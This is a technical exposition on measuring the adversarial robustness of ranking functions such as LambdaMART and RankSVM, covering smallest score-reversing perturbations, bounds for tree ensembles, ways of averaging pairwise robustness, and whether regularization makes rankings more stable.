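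Some of these methods accept a perturbation that only produces a tie, bringing the sum exactly to the threshold, so they would return 1 instead of 1.41 for the first pair. Putting the threshold between t and the next possible score, for instance at 2.5, prevents this.

Ranking also involves more thresholds, because each lower document has a separate one for every document above it. A list of 20 documents contains 190 such pairs. However, several of the methods find or bound the highest score that an input can reach within a budget, the largest perturbation size allowed. We can compare that one number with the scores of all the higher documents.

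The experiments described below all apply these methods to classifiers, on data such as images, spam and medical records, and none computes smallest reversals for LambdaMART. Goren and colleagues consider it quite difficult to compare ranking functions by their smallest changes, so they study the effects of a given change instead.

### Deciding whether a reversal exists

For some ensembles, even deciding whether any reversal exists is hard. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that deciding whether any input brings a tree ensemble's output above a threshold is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

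Their proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem has a list of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables, and a clause is true if at least one of its conditions holds. The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a feature, which counts as true if it exceeds 0.5.
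2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables.
3. The one leaf that makes the clause false has a value of minus the number of clauses. All other leaves have a value of 1.
4. A single false clause therefore makes the total negative, and the total is positive exactly when every clause is true.

With 13 clauses, an assignment that makes all of them true scores 13, and one that makes a single clause false scores 12 − 13 = −1.

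The argument extends to pairs of documents if every tree first tests a new feature and gives a document 0 points when that feature exceeds 0.5. A document d₁ with a value of 1 for this feature then scores 0 in total, and another document can overtake it only if some assignment makes all the clauses true. Even deciding whether a pair's robustness is finite is therefore NP-complete, whatever norm measures the perturbation.

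This is a worst-case result. The trees that LambdaMART learns need not resemble trees constructed from a logic problem, and Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles from common training methods may be easy to handle in practice.

### Exact values from integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues compute the exact smallest perturbation with a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1, and standard solvers exist for it. The program has four parts:

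- A 0-or-1 variable for each distinct split records the side on which the perturbed input lies. Constraints exclude contradictions, such as a feature that is below 3 but not below 5.
- A variable for each leaf marks whether the input reaches it. Constraints allow one marked leaf per tree and make it agree with the splits.
- Another constraint requires the values of the marked leaves to add up to at least the threshold.
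- The objective is the squared size of the perturbation. The splits on a feature confine it to an interval, and the cheapest way into that interval is to its nearest end. The cost of each feature is therefore a weighted sum of the split variables, plus a constant.

For the first pair in the example, let a be 1 if d₂ crosses the split in x₁ and 0 otherwise, and define b the same way for x₂. The program minimizes a + b, subject to 2a + b > 2. The only solution is a = b = 1, with a squared size of 2. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the minimum is again an infimum, and use an extra step of 0.0001 to carry the input across a split.

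The program can also include constraints between features, such as requiring that exactly one feature in a group be nonzero. For ranking, such constraints could exclude some of the feature vectors that no document could have.

Kantchelian and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the digit 2 from the digit 6. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees misclassified 0.25 percent of the test images, compared with 1.5 percent for linear classifiers. The researchers then measured the smallest perturbations that fooled each model on 100 images that every model had classified correctly. The boosted trees and a random forest, which combines many separately trained trees, were the easiest to fool under all four measures of perturbation size, in a comparison that included linear classifiers and a neural network. Goren and colleagues similarly found that LambdaMART's rankings were less robust than RankSVM's,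 but the size of the difference may not carry over, because the digit classifiers used 784 pixels as features and the rankers used only 26 features.

Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a boosted ensemble on images altered in up to 28 pixels to mislead it. It became the most robust of all the models by the number of pixels an attacker must change, but it was less robust than the ordinary boosted ensemble under the Euclidean, L1 and maximum norms. Training against one kind of change can therefore make a tree ensemble weaker against others. This training also made the exact size of the smallest change much harder to find, and the solver was still searching after a day.

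### One tree, and bounds for many

For a single tree, the smallest reversal is easy to find. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compute the box of inputs that reach each leaf and its distance from the original input. For each feature, the distance is zero if the input lies within the box's interval, and otherwise the gap to the nearest end. To move d₂ above d₁ by changing only d₂, we take the closest leaf to d₂ with a value above f(d₁).

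The two-split function can also be written as one tree with four leaves. The leaf with value 2 is at a distance of 1 from d₂ but only produces a tie, so the smallest reversal is to the leaf with value 3, at a distance of 1.41. The time needed to find it grows linearly with the number of nodes. Chen and colleagues use the maximum norm. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) extends the linear-time method to the Euclidean and other norms.

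With many trees, a perturbation that reaches a good leaf in one tree may rule out the good leaves in another. Chen and colleagues represent these conflicts as a graph in which each leaf is a node and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. Because the boxes have parallel sides, they all share a common point if every two of them overlap. A choice of one leaf per tree is therefore possible exactly when lines join all the chosen leaves to one another. A reversal within a given budget exists if one of these choices, using only leaves within the budget, has a total above f(d₁).

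Listing all the possible choices can take exponential time. For a fixed number of features the time is polynomial, but the number of features is the exponent, so this is little help for a ranker with 26. Chen and colleagues therefore compute a bound as well:

1. Discard every leaf that the input cannot reach within the budget.
2. Add up the highest remaining value in each tree, ignoring conflicts between trees. No perturbation within the budget can achieve a higher total, so if the total is not above f(d₁), no reversal exists within that budget.
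3. If the total is too high to settle the question, merge the trees in small groups. List the possible choices within each group, treat each choice as a leaf of one larger tree, and add up the best values again.
4. Repeat the merging for a tighter bound. With enough merging the total becomes exact, but one can stop at any stage.

A search over budgets then finds the largest one for which the bound rules out a reversal. Chen and colleagues compared this lower bound with exact values on nine data sets, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1. For ordinary boosted trees, the average bound was 66 to 100 percent of the average exact value, and the method was 3.4 to 3,163 times faster than the exact one. The largest speedup was on HIGGS, a particle physics data set, where the exact method took 68 minutes per example and the bound took 1.29 seconds and was 79 percent of the exact value. Letting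 the 0-or-1 variables in the integer program take fractional values also gives a lower bound, but on HIGGS this took 50 minutes and reached only about an eighth of the exact value.

Any perturbation that reverses a pair gives an upper bound on the pair's robustness, so a fast search for short reversals complements the lower bound. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a search that starts from an altered input the ensemble already puts in the other class. Each step considers inputs that reach a different leaf in just one tree, and moves to the one closest to the original that keeps the changed class. The search stops when no such move shortens the perturbation. On nine data sets, the average perturbation size under the maximum norm was between 1.00 and 2.15 times the exact minimum. For boosted trees that recognize all ten digits, the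 average Euclidean size was 0.072, compared with an exact minimum of 0.043, and the search took 0.24 seconds, compared with 32.5 for the exact method.

The lower and upper bounds can be fairly close together. For a data set on types of forest, both papers report an average exact value of 0.028 under the maximum norm. The lower bound of Chen and colleagues averages 0.022, and the search by Zhang and colleagues gives an upper bound of 0.032. In ranking, a change budget below a pair's lower bound is too small to reverse the pair's order, and a budget above the upper bound is large enough. Only budgets between the two bounds would require the exact method.

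### Ensembles trained to be easy to check

Another approach is to train the trees so that they rarely conflict. Calzavara and colleagues define a large-spread ensemble as one in which thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart, where k is the largest perturbation we consider. A feature that moves by at most k can then cross thresholds in only one tree. Perturbations that affect different trees must change different features, so we can examine each tree separately and add the perturbations.

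Their ensembles decide by majority vote. To check an ensemble, they find the smallest perturbation that changes each tree's vote, then see whether the majority that needs the least perturbation can be changed within the allowed limit. To train one, they start from a random forest, select trees with few conflicting thresholds and move the remaining conflicts apart. For an ensemble of 101 trees that classifies images as 2 or 6, checking the whole test set took 129 seconds. SILVA, a tool that checks ordinary ensembles, took 14,448 seconds on a traditional forest of the same size and failed on 190 images within its time and memory limits. In most cases the restriction reduced accuracy by at most 0.03, but on a malware data set, accuracy for the larger ensembles fell from 0.98 to 0.89 or 0.88.

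LambdaMART adds up leaf values instead of counting votes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) covers this case, in which trees differ in the points they can add and in the perturbation this requires. Under the maximum norm, the problem can be solved in linear time. Because the trees use different features, an attacker can reach the best available leaf in every tree at once, so the sum that Chen and colleagues use as a bound is exact.

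Under the Euclidean norm, the squared sizes of the changes add up, and the attacker has to choose which trees to target. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. The two-split function has large spread, since its trees use different features. For d₂, one tree can contribute 2 points and the other 1, and each requires a change of squared size 1. Exceeding a gap of 2 takes both changes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* proves that the problem is NP-hard under the Euclidean norm even with large spread, but also gives a practical solution, which scales the squared sizes to whole numbers and fills in a table with the largest total gain for every limit up to k.

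The gains in such a table depend only on the lower document, so one table for d₂ would give its smallest reversal against every document above it, up to any rounding of the costs. For each pair, the size of that reversal is the smallest budget whose gain exceeds the score gap. If no budget up to k is enough, we know only that the pair's robustness is greater than k.

The large-spread boosted ensembles were at most 0.03 less accurate than ordinary ones. Checking 500 examples from a spam data set under the maximum norm took 4 seconds, compared with up to 2,142 seconds for SILVA on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On digits, SILVA was equally fast or faster. The experiments covered the maximum norm, the L1 norm and the number of changed features, but not the Euclidean norm that Goren and colleagues use.

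The data sets in these experiments have at least 254 features. A ranker with only 26 features would have much less room to keep its thresholds apart. The training method for boosted trees rejects any split that is too close to a threshold in an earlier tree, and may have to stop adding trees. A LambdaMART ranker might therefore meet the condition only for a very small k, or only with lower ranking quality.

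### When both documents move

If d₁ can move too, its score is no longer a fixed threshold. We can then put the features of both documents in one vector of 2m numbers. A reversal by perturbations v₁ and v₂ requires

f(d₂ + v₂) − f(d₁ + v₁) > 0.

The first term is the original ensemble, applied to the features of d₂. The second is a copy with the sign of every leaf value flipped, applied to the features of d₁. The difference is therefore also a tree ensemble, with twice as many trees and features and a threshold of zero, so integer programming and the graph method still apply. Chen and colleagues similarly join the trees of two classes in a multiclass classifier and flip the signs of the leaf values in one set, although both sets take the same input.

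Moving both documents can reverse a pair that moving either one alone cannot. Take d₁ = (6, 4) and d₂ = (4, 2), which score 3 and 0, the highest and lowest possible scores. Moving d₂ alone cannot raise it above d₁, and moving d₁ alone cannot drop it below d₂. But if d₁ moves to (5, 4), it scores 1, because its first feature no longer exceeds 5. If d₂ also moves to just beyond (5, 2), it scores 2 and ranks above d₁. The joint perturbation has a size of about 1.41. Infinite pairwise robustness therefore rules out a reversal only while the higher document stays the same, which is not a safe assumption when both authors edit their pages or noise affects every document.

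## The expected smallest change over all pairs

Some pairs in a ranking may be far easier to reverse than others. To describe a ranking function with one number per query, Goren and colleagues average the pairwise robustness over pairs. Let D be the set of documents and P a probability distribution over them. Expected pairwise robustness is the expected value

ρ_pair(f; q) = E[ρ_pair(f; d₁, d₂, q)],

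where two draws produce the pair:

1. Draw d₁ from D according to P.
2. Remove every document that scores above d₁. Draw d₂ from the rest, with the probabilities in P rescaled to add up to 1.

The second draw selects d₂ only from documents that score no higher than d₁, as the definition for a single pair requires. These include documents that tie with d₁. They also include d₁ itself, so the two draws can produce the same document.

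The measure averages the worst case for each pair, which is the smallest perturbation of d₂ that reverses the order. A high average can still include pairs that are easy to reverse. It also does not predict how far an ordinary edit must move a document to reverse a pair, because most directions are much less effective than the best one. For a linear function with 26 features, a step in a random direction typically changes the score only about a fifth as much as a step of the same size along w.

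*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) counts the average smallest perturbation among the original definitions of adversarial robustness. For classifiers, this average gives every input the same weight, but for rankings someone has to decide how much weight each pair gets.

### The mean and the weakest pair

Suppose two linear functions, A and B, score the same four documents, and each has a weight vector of length 5. A gives scores of 18, 13, 12 and 2, and B gives 18, 15, 12 and 9. The robustness of each pair of documents is its score gap divided by 5.

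| Ranks of the pair | Robustness under A | Robustness under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 and 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 and 4 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.6 |

By the mean, A is the more robust function. By the weakest pair, B is three times as robust as A.

A's higher mean comes entirely from its last document. If s₁ to s₄ are the scores in descending order, the six gaps add up to 3s₁ + s₂ − s₃ − 3s₄. The top and bottom scores therefore count three times as much as the middle two, and one very poor document at the bottom can make the whole ranking look robust. If A's last document scored 9 instead of 2, A's mean would fall to 0.93, below B's, even though A's top three documents would be just as easy to reorder as before.

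The minimum, by contrast, depends on a single close pair. For any ranking function, linear or not, some pair of neighbours in the ranking attains this minimum. A change that lifts a document above one with a higher score also lifts it above everything in between, so overtaking the document directly above never requires a larger change than overtaking one further up. Finding the minimum for 20 documents therefore takes 19 calculations instead of 190. The minimum never rises as the list grows, so it is a poor basis for comparing lists of different lengths.

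A similar minimum applies when all the scores can change at once. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) considers rankings that combine many preferences by the Borda method. It shows that the smallest change to the list of scores that affects the order has size Δ/√2, where Δ is the smallest gap between any two scores. The two closest scores each move by Δ/2 and meet in the middle. The smallest change is 0.71 score points for A and 2.12 for B.

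The minimum and the overall level can disagree in practice, as they have in boosting, a method that builds a classifier from many simple ones. An example's margin in boosting measures how decisively the combined vote favours the correct class. According to *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008), arc-gv achieves larger minimum margins than the better-known AdaBoost when the complexity of the simple classifiers is controlled, but AdaBoost achieves much higher margins overall and generally does better on test data. That is a reason not to judge a function by its weakest case alone, but the goal in boosting is accuracy on new data. The minimum is the relevant number when an attacker can choose which pair to reverse, because the attacker will choose the weakest one.

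### Which pairs the two draws favour

The mean of 1.63 for A gives the six distinct pairs equal weight. The definition of Goren and colleagues does not, even if P is uniform. With n documents and no ties, the first draw selects the document at rank i with probability 1/n, and the second draw then chooses among n − i + 1 documents. A pair whose higher document has rank i therefore has a probability of

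1/(n(n − i + 1)).

In the list of four, this probability is 1/16 for each pair that includes the top document, 1/12 for each pair of the second document with a lower one, and 1/8 for the pair of the third and fourth documents. The remaining 25/48, or about 52 percent, is the probability of drawing a document paired with itself. Under a linear function, such pairs have a robustness of zero.

For A, the average score gaps for each choice of d₁ are 6.75, 4, 5 and 0. Their mean is 3.94, and dividing it by 5 gives an expected value of 0.79. For B, the averages are 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 0, which give 0.45. Both expected values are about half the means over distinct pairs, almost entirely because they include self-pairs. The self-pairs' share falls as the list grows, from about 46 percent for five documents, roughly the length of the lists in Goren and colleagues' experiments, to 18 percent for 20. Expected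 values from lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable unless they exclude self-pairs.

The draws also favour the bottom of the list. With 20 documents, the last two form a pair with probability 1/40, and the top two with probability 1/400. But searchers typically scan only about the first ten links, as Joachims notes. A distribution P that favours highly ranked documents can correct this. If each of the four documents has twice the probability of the next one down, the top pair has 3.2 times the weight of the bottom pair.

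Goren and colleagues do not specify P, the distribution over pairs. In *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, Cheng (2026) averages the influence of each feature over pairs of items and likewise treats the distribution over pairs as a choice made outside the theory. Cheng's examples are weighting by exposure, emphasis on the top of the list, and a uniform distribution for diagnosis.

An average that weights the top ranks heavily can hide weaknesses lower down. *One Word is Enough* (2026) describes attacks that change a single word of a document to raise its position under a neural ranker. It finds that documents at about ranks 40 to 80 are most susceptible, a pattern that overall success rates do not reveal. Changes at those ranks can matter because many search systems pass only the best candidates from a fast first ranker to a slower second one, so a document near the cutoff may gain or lose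 its place. Reporting a separate average for each range of ranks would show such a weakness, which any single weighted average could hide.

The two-step draw also makes functions harder to compare. The documents that remain for the second draw depend on the function's own ranking, so two functions that order the same documents differently give the same pair different weights. Part of the difference between their expected values then comes from these weights. Drawing uniformly from the distinct pairs avoids this.

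The definition covers one query, so a function's overall value requires a second average, over queries. Averaging within each query first gives every query the same weight. Pooling all the pairs would let long lists dominate, since a list of 20 documents has 19 times as many pairs as a list of five.

### Does the pairwise average always exceed the pointwise average?

Goren and colleagues claim in Proposition 2 that expected pairwise robustness is never lower than expected pointwise robustness. They call this a trivial observation. For any single pair, ρ_pair(f; d₁, d₂, q) is indeed never below ρ_point(f; d₂, q).

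The argument fails at the step from single pairs to averages. The pointwise average is taken over documents drawn from P. In the pairwise average, the document that moves is d₂, which is drawn from the documents that score no higher than d₁, so high-scoring documents get less weight. If those are the documents with high pointwise robustness, the pairwise average can be lower than the pointwise average.

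The following counterexample is not in Goren and colleagues' paper, but it is easy to check by hand. Let f depend on one feature, x:

- f = 2 when x is at most 0;
- f = 0.5 when x is above 0 and at most 2;
- f = 0 when x is above 2 and below 9;
- f = 1 when x is 9 or more.

A single regression tree with three splits can compute this function. For example, suppose two documents at x = 10 and x = 3 have scores of 1 and 0, and P is uniform.

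The document at 10 can raise its score only by moving to 0, a distance of 10. The document at 3 can raise its score by moving to 2, a distance of 1. Expected pointwise robustness is therefore (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5.

The draws for pairwise robustness have three possible outcomes:

| d₁ | d₂ | Probability | Smallest reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 10 | x = 10 | 1/4 | 10 |
| x = 10 | x = 3 | 1/4 | 3 |
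| x = 3 | x = 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the middle row, moving the lower document up to 9 would only produce a tie, so it has to move down to 0. The expected value is 2.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 3.75, which is less than 5.5. Excluding self-pairs makes the discrepancy larger, because the only remaining pair has a robustness of 3.

The proposition becomes true if both averages use the distribution of d₂. In the example, the document at 3 is d₂ with probability 3/4. With these weights, the pointwise average is 0.25·10 + 0.75·1 = 3.25, which is below 3.75, as the proposition requires. The original proposition also holds for linear functions with nonzero weights, because their pointwise robustness is always zero. It can fail for tree-based functions. The higher a document scores, the fewer regions of feature space give a higher score, so its pointwise robustness can be large.

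### Infinite values, medians and caps

A more practical problem is that tree-based functions can give a pair infinite robustness, which happens when the higher-ranked document already has the trees' maximum score. If one such pair has positive probability, the mean is infinite. It is then the same for a function with one irreversible document as for one with many, and it gives no information about the pairs that a small change would reverse.

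Replacing the mean with the median is one solution. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) summarizes each classifier by the median smallest perturbation, and counts a failed search for a perturbation as infinite. The paper uses the median because outliers hardly affect it and it requires no choice of threshold. The *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a competition for image classifiers and attacks on them, also scored each classifier by a median, but substituted a conservative upper bound when no attack succeeded.

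The median is finite only if more than half of the values are. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), for example, leaves gaps in its plots of median distances wherever an attack succeeded on fewer than half of the inputs. In a ranking of n documents, if no change can move the top document below any other, 2/n of the distinct pairs have infinite robustness. This is 10 percent of the pairs for 20 documents and 40 percent for five, but 50 percent for four, so the median is infinite too. The median also does not show how fragile the weakest pairs are. It is 1.6 for A and 0.9 for B, and A's would still be 1.6 if its weakest pair had a robustness of 0.001.

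Another solution is to cap the values, so that any robustness above a limit c counts as c. This suits cases in which nobody would make a change larger than c. The choice of c can change which function looks better. With a cap of 0.5, the mean over distinct pairs is 0.45 for A and 0.50 for B. With a cap of 1, it is 0.87 for A and 0.80 for B. The two functions have equal means at a cap of 0.8.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani et al., 2016) avoids infinite values by reporting two statistics for a threshold ε. The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with a robustness of at most ε. The adversarial severity is the mean robustness of those inputs, so a lower value means worse failures. Applied to pairs with ε = 0.7, A has a frequency of 1/6 and a severity of 0.2, while B has a frequency of 1/2 and a severity of 0.6. A has fewer fragile pairs than B, but its one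 fragile pair is much more fragile. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies.

A curve preserves more information than any of these numbers. For each perturbation size ε, it gives the share of pairs with robustness greater than ε. The curve starts to fall from 1 at the least robust pair and reaches one half at the median. The area under it is the mean, and the area up to c is the capped mean. Between ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.8, A's curve stays at 5/6 while B's falls from 1 to 1/2.

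Such crossings are common among real classifiers. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared networks that classify small photographs when each pixel could change by at most ε. At ε = 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 38 percent of the images, and one trained to minimize a provable bound on its errors misclassified 43 percent. At ε = 4/255, the first network did worse, misclassifying 68 percent against the second's 57 percent. Risse and colleagues also examined 22 recent papers on robustness and found that 12 reported results for only one threshold.

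The choice of perturbation size can have a large effect on published rankings of classifiers. The public benchmark RobustBench ranks robust classifiers at one reference size. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied that size in *Adversarial Frontiers*, and 17 of the classifiers for small photographs moved by at least five positions under the Euclidean norm. They propose comparing whole curves across perturbation sizes, and rank classifiers by how far each curve lies below the best value that any model achieves at each size.

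All these statistics assume that the smallest perturbations are known. As Scionis and colleagues point out, a search that may miss the smallest perturbation gives only an upper bound, so the average is too high whenever the search misses it. If this happens more often for one function than for another, the comparison between them is biased. Bastani and colleagues, for example, retrained a network on adversarial examples from one search method. The network became more robust according to that method's estimates, but not according to those of their own, more accurate method.

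### Comparing two functions

The comparison between A and B depends on the units of the features, even when their weight vectors have equal length. Let A's weights be (3, 4) and B's be (5, 0), with the same scores as before. Expressing the first feature in units one tenth as large leaves the scores unchanged but changes the weights to (0.3, 4) and (0.5, 0), with lengths of 4.01 and 0.5. The mean smallest change over distinct pairs rises from 1.63 to 2.04 for A and from 1.0 to 10 for B, so B now has the larger mean.

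Changing the norm can do the same. Suppose instead A spreads its weight over 25 features, each with a weight of 1, and B puts a weight of 5 on a single feature. Both weight vectors still have a Euclidean length of 5. Under the maximum norm, however, the score gap is divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 25 for A and 5 for B, so the means are 0.33 and 1.0. Risse and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, changing the norm keeps the shape of each robustness curve but can change whether two curves cross.

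The functions must therefore share their documents, features, units and norm. Shared units are not necessarily meaningful, however. The same problem arises in work on attacks against classifiers of tabular data. *CaFA* (2025) argues for measuring distances on standardized features, while *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) argues that the main constraint should be the cost of a change to the adversary rather than similarity. The 2022 paper gives the example of a transaction whose amount changes from $200 to $201, where it makes little sense to ask whether the change is perceptible.

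The feature scaling must also match that of the system in use. Petrozziello, Sommeregger and Lim (2024) report in *Scale-Invariant Learning-to-Rank* that at the travel company Expedia, differences in feature scaling between the training data and the live system can make rankings unreliable. Robustness values computed on the training data would not describe such a system, because its documents would have different vectors and possibly a different order.

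When ranking functions take different inputs, such as a RankSVM with 26 features and a neural ranker that uses embeddings, no choice of units makes the perturbation sizes directly comparable. One can instead compare each function's robustness with typical distances in its own feature space. Fawzi and colleagues do this for classifiers, using the average distance from a training point to one of the opposite class. For rankings, one could divide the mean robustness by the mean distance between the documents of a pair. This ratio stays the same if all features are multiplied by a common factor, but it still depends on the relative scaling of the features. Equal ratios may also correspond to very different amounts of editing in the two spaces.

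## Stability under a given change, and the effect of regularization

Finding the smallest reversal means searching over every possible change to a document. Goren and colleagues also ask how far a document's score can move when its vector moves by a given v. They use the result to argue that regularization, which penalizes long weight vectors during training, makes rankings more robust. Their argument is correct for scores but does not hold in general for the order of documents, because a shorter weight vector also brings the scores closer together.

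### Three definitions of stability

Goren and colleagues call a ranking function f pointwise stable at level K with respect to a change v if, for every document d,

|f(d + v) − f(d)| ≤ K‖v‖.

The level K limits how many points the score can move per unit of change, so a lower K means a more stable function. A function that is stable at one level is also stable at every higher level, so only the lowest such level is informative.

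Adding v to any document changes a linear function's score by w·v, so the function's lowest level for a given v is |w·v|/‖v‖. With w = (3, 4), this is 3 for a change in the first feature alone, 4 for a change in the second alone, and 5 for a change parallel to w. It is 0 for the change (4, −3), because the first feature adds 12 to the score and the second subtracts 12. The lowest level that covers all changes is ‖w‖, which is 5 here.

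A function is Lipschitz if a single K covers all changes. Sums of regression trees are not Lipschitz, because their scores jump at thresholds. In the function with two splits described earlier, the first tree adds 2 points once the first feature exceeds 5. A change of 0.1 in that feature can add 2 points, which requires a K of 20, and a change of 0.01 can do the same, which requires a K of 200. Each change has a finite K, but no single K covers them all, so arguments that rely on a single stability level do not apply to LambdaMART.

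The second definition concerns pairs. The order of two documents depends on the sign of f(d₂) − f(d₁). If d₂ moves by v, this difference changes by

Δ = |(f(d₂ + v) − f(d₁)) − (f(d₂) − f(d₁))|,

and f is pairwise stable at level K if Δ ≤ K‖v‖ for every pair. But f(d₁) cancels, which leaves |f(d₂ + v) − f(d₂)|. Since d₂ can be any document, pairwise stability at level K is the same condition as pointwise stability at level K. Goren and colleagues acknowledge that their definition falls back on the one document that changes. They consider it highly difficult to derive a bound that accounts for the relations within every pair.

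As a result, pairwise stability does not depend on the score gaps. Functions A and B from the comparison of averages both have a weight vector of length 5, so both have a stability level of 5, but the weakest pair under B is three times as robust as the weakest pair under A.

If d₁ moves by v₁ while d₂ moves by v₂, the condition for simultaneous pairwise stability is

|(f(d₂ + v₂) − f(d₁ + v₁)) − (f(d₂) − f(d₁))| ≤ K(‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖).

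The left side is the change in d₂'s score minus the change in d₁'s score. By the triangle inequality, it is at most the sum of the sizes of the two changes. If f is pointwise stable at level K for both v₁ and v₂, that sum is at most K‖v₁‖ + K‖v₂‖, so the condition holds at level K.

For a linear function, there is a tighter bound in between:

|w·v₂ − w·v₁| ≤ ‖w‖‖v₂ − v₁‖ ≤ ‖w‖(‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖).

If both authors change their documents' vectors by (1, 1), the first two expressions are zero and the last is 14.1 for w = (3, 4). All three are equal when the documents move in opposite directions along w.

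The bound also guarantees that if no document in a list moves by more than r, no pair with a score gap above 2Kr can reverse. For K = 5 and r = 0.4, the limit is 4 points. A's scores are 18, 13, 12 and 2, so only its second and third documents are close enough to change places. B's scores are 18, 15, 12 and 9, so all three pairs of neighbours are close enough.

### A lower bound on pairwise robustness

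Suppose that f has stability level K for all changes and that two documents have a score gap of g. A perturbation v can reverse the pair only if it raises the lower document's score by more than g. It can raise the score by at most K‖v‖, so ‖v‖ must exceed g/K. Hence

ρ_pair ≥ g/K.

For a linear function with K = ‖w‖, the two sides are equal.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding result for classifiers. If a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L, the predicted class cannot change unless the input moves by more than the gap between the top two scores, divided by √2·L. The factor √2 arises because all the scores depend on the same input, so one change can lower the top score and raise the next. In ranking, the factor is not needed if only the lower document changes, but it applies if both documents change and we measure their perturbations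 as a single concatenated vector.

For nonlinear functions, the bound can be much too low. Suppose a score depends on one feature and rises by 1 point per unit until the feature reaches 10, then by 10 points per unit. The smallest K that holds for all changes is 10. Documents at 2 and 7 have a score gap of 5, so the bound is 0.5, but the lower document has to move by 5 to close the gap.

A further problem with neural networks is that their Lipschitz constant is usually unknown. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper limit, but Brau and colleagues describe this limit as typically far too pessimistic, and overestimating K makes g/K too small. They also exclude attention layers when they describe standard networks as Lipschitz, and the language models in most neural rankers depend on these layers. In their view,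 the bound becomes useful only if training produces both a known constant and large gaps between scores. A low K is not enough without large gaps, and regularization faces the same difficulty.

### Does stronger regularization make rankings more robust?

Consider a linear function that minimizes a training loss plus λ‖w‖, where λ sets the strength of regularization. Goren and colleagues argue as follows:

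1. A larger λ gives a shorter w.
2. A shorter w gives a lower stability level K.
3. With a lower K, there is a lower limit on how far a given change can move the score difference of a pair.
4. The difference is therefore less likely to change sign, and fewer pairs reverse.

The first two steps imply their Corollary 1, that stronger regularization increases pointwise stability. All four steps imply Corollary 2, that stronger regularization makes rankings less likely to change when documents change. Both corollaries assume that other things are equal ("ceteris paribus").

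The first step has a short proof. Let w minimize the objective at strength λ, and let w′ minimize it at a greater strength λ′. If L is the loss, then

L(w) + λ‖w‖ ≤ L(w′) + λ‖w′‖ and L(w′) + λ′‖w′‖ ≤ L(w) + λ′‖w‖.

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the loss terms gives (λ′ − λ)‖w′‖ ≤ (λ′ − λ)‖w‖, so ‖w′‖ ≤ ‖w‖. The same proof works when the penalty is the squared length, as in RankSVM. The second and third steps follow from K = ‖w‖, so Corollary 1 holds.

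The fourth step fails because shortening w can also reduce the score gaps. Doubling w doubles K and every score gap but doesn't change the order of the feature vectors, so exactly the same changes reverse the same pairs. For any distribution of changes, the probability of a reversal depends only on the direction of w.

The same point is familiar from classification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that multiplying a linear separator by a positive constant does not change the classifier, and concludes that one should normalize the separator's length before describing the limit of training. Neural networks commonly divide all their scores by a constant called the temperature, which *LiST* treats as dividing the Lipschitz constant by the same number. Changing the temperature can therefore give a network almost any stability level without changing which score is highest.

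Corollary 2 does hold if "other things" include the score gaps, because g/‖w‖ rises when ‖w‖ falls and g stays the same. But a shorter w can preserve a gap only by pointing more nearly in the direction of d₁ − d₂. In the earlier worked example, d₁ − d₂ = (−1, 2), and w = (3, 4), which has length 5, gives a gap of 5. The weight vector (−1, 2) gives the same gap with a length of only 2.24. The pair's robustness rises from 1 to 2.24, entirely because of the new direction. The first feature now has a negative weight, so other documents may well change places.

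### A RankSVM with two training pairs

Whether regularization improves the direction depends on the training data and on how one summarizes robustness. An example small enough to solve by hand shows this. Suppose that RankSVM has two training pairs, and that subtracting the less relevant document's vector from the more relevant one's gives x₁ = (2, 3) for the first pair and x₂ = (2, −1) for the second. In the version of the objective that Goren and colleagues use to describe the role of λ, RankSVM minimizes

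(λ/2)‖w‖² + the average of max(0, 1 − w·x) over the training pairs.

| λ | w | Length of w (lowest K) | Robustness of first pair | Robustness of second pair | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | (0.38, 0.08) | 0.39 | 2.55 | 1.77 | 2.16 |
| 7 | (0.29, 0.14) | 0.32 | 3.13 | 1.34 | 2.24 |
| 14 | (0.14, 0.07) | 0.16 | 3.13 | 1.34 | 2.24 |

As λ rises from 1 to 7, K falls and the mean robustness increases, as one would expect from Corollary 2. However, the weaker pair becomes about a third less robust. Doubling λ to 14 halves K and does not change the order of any documents, inside or outside the training set.

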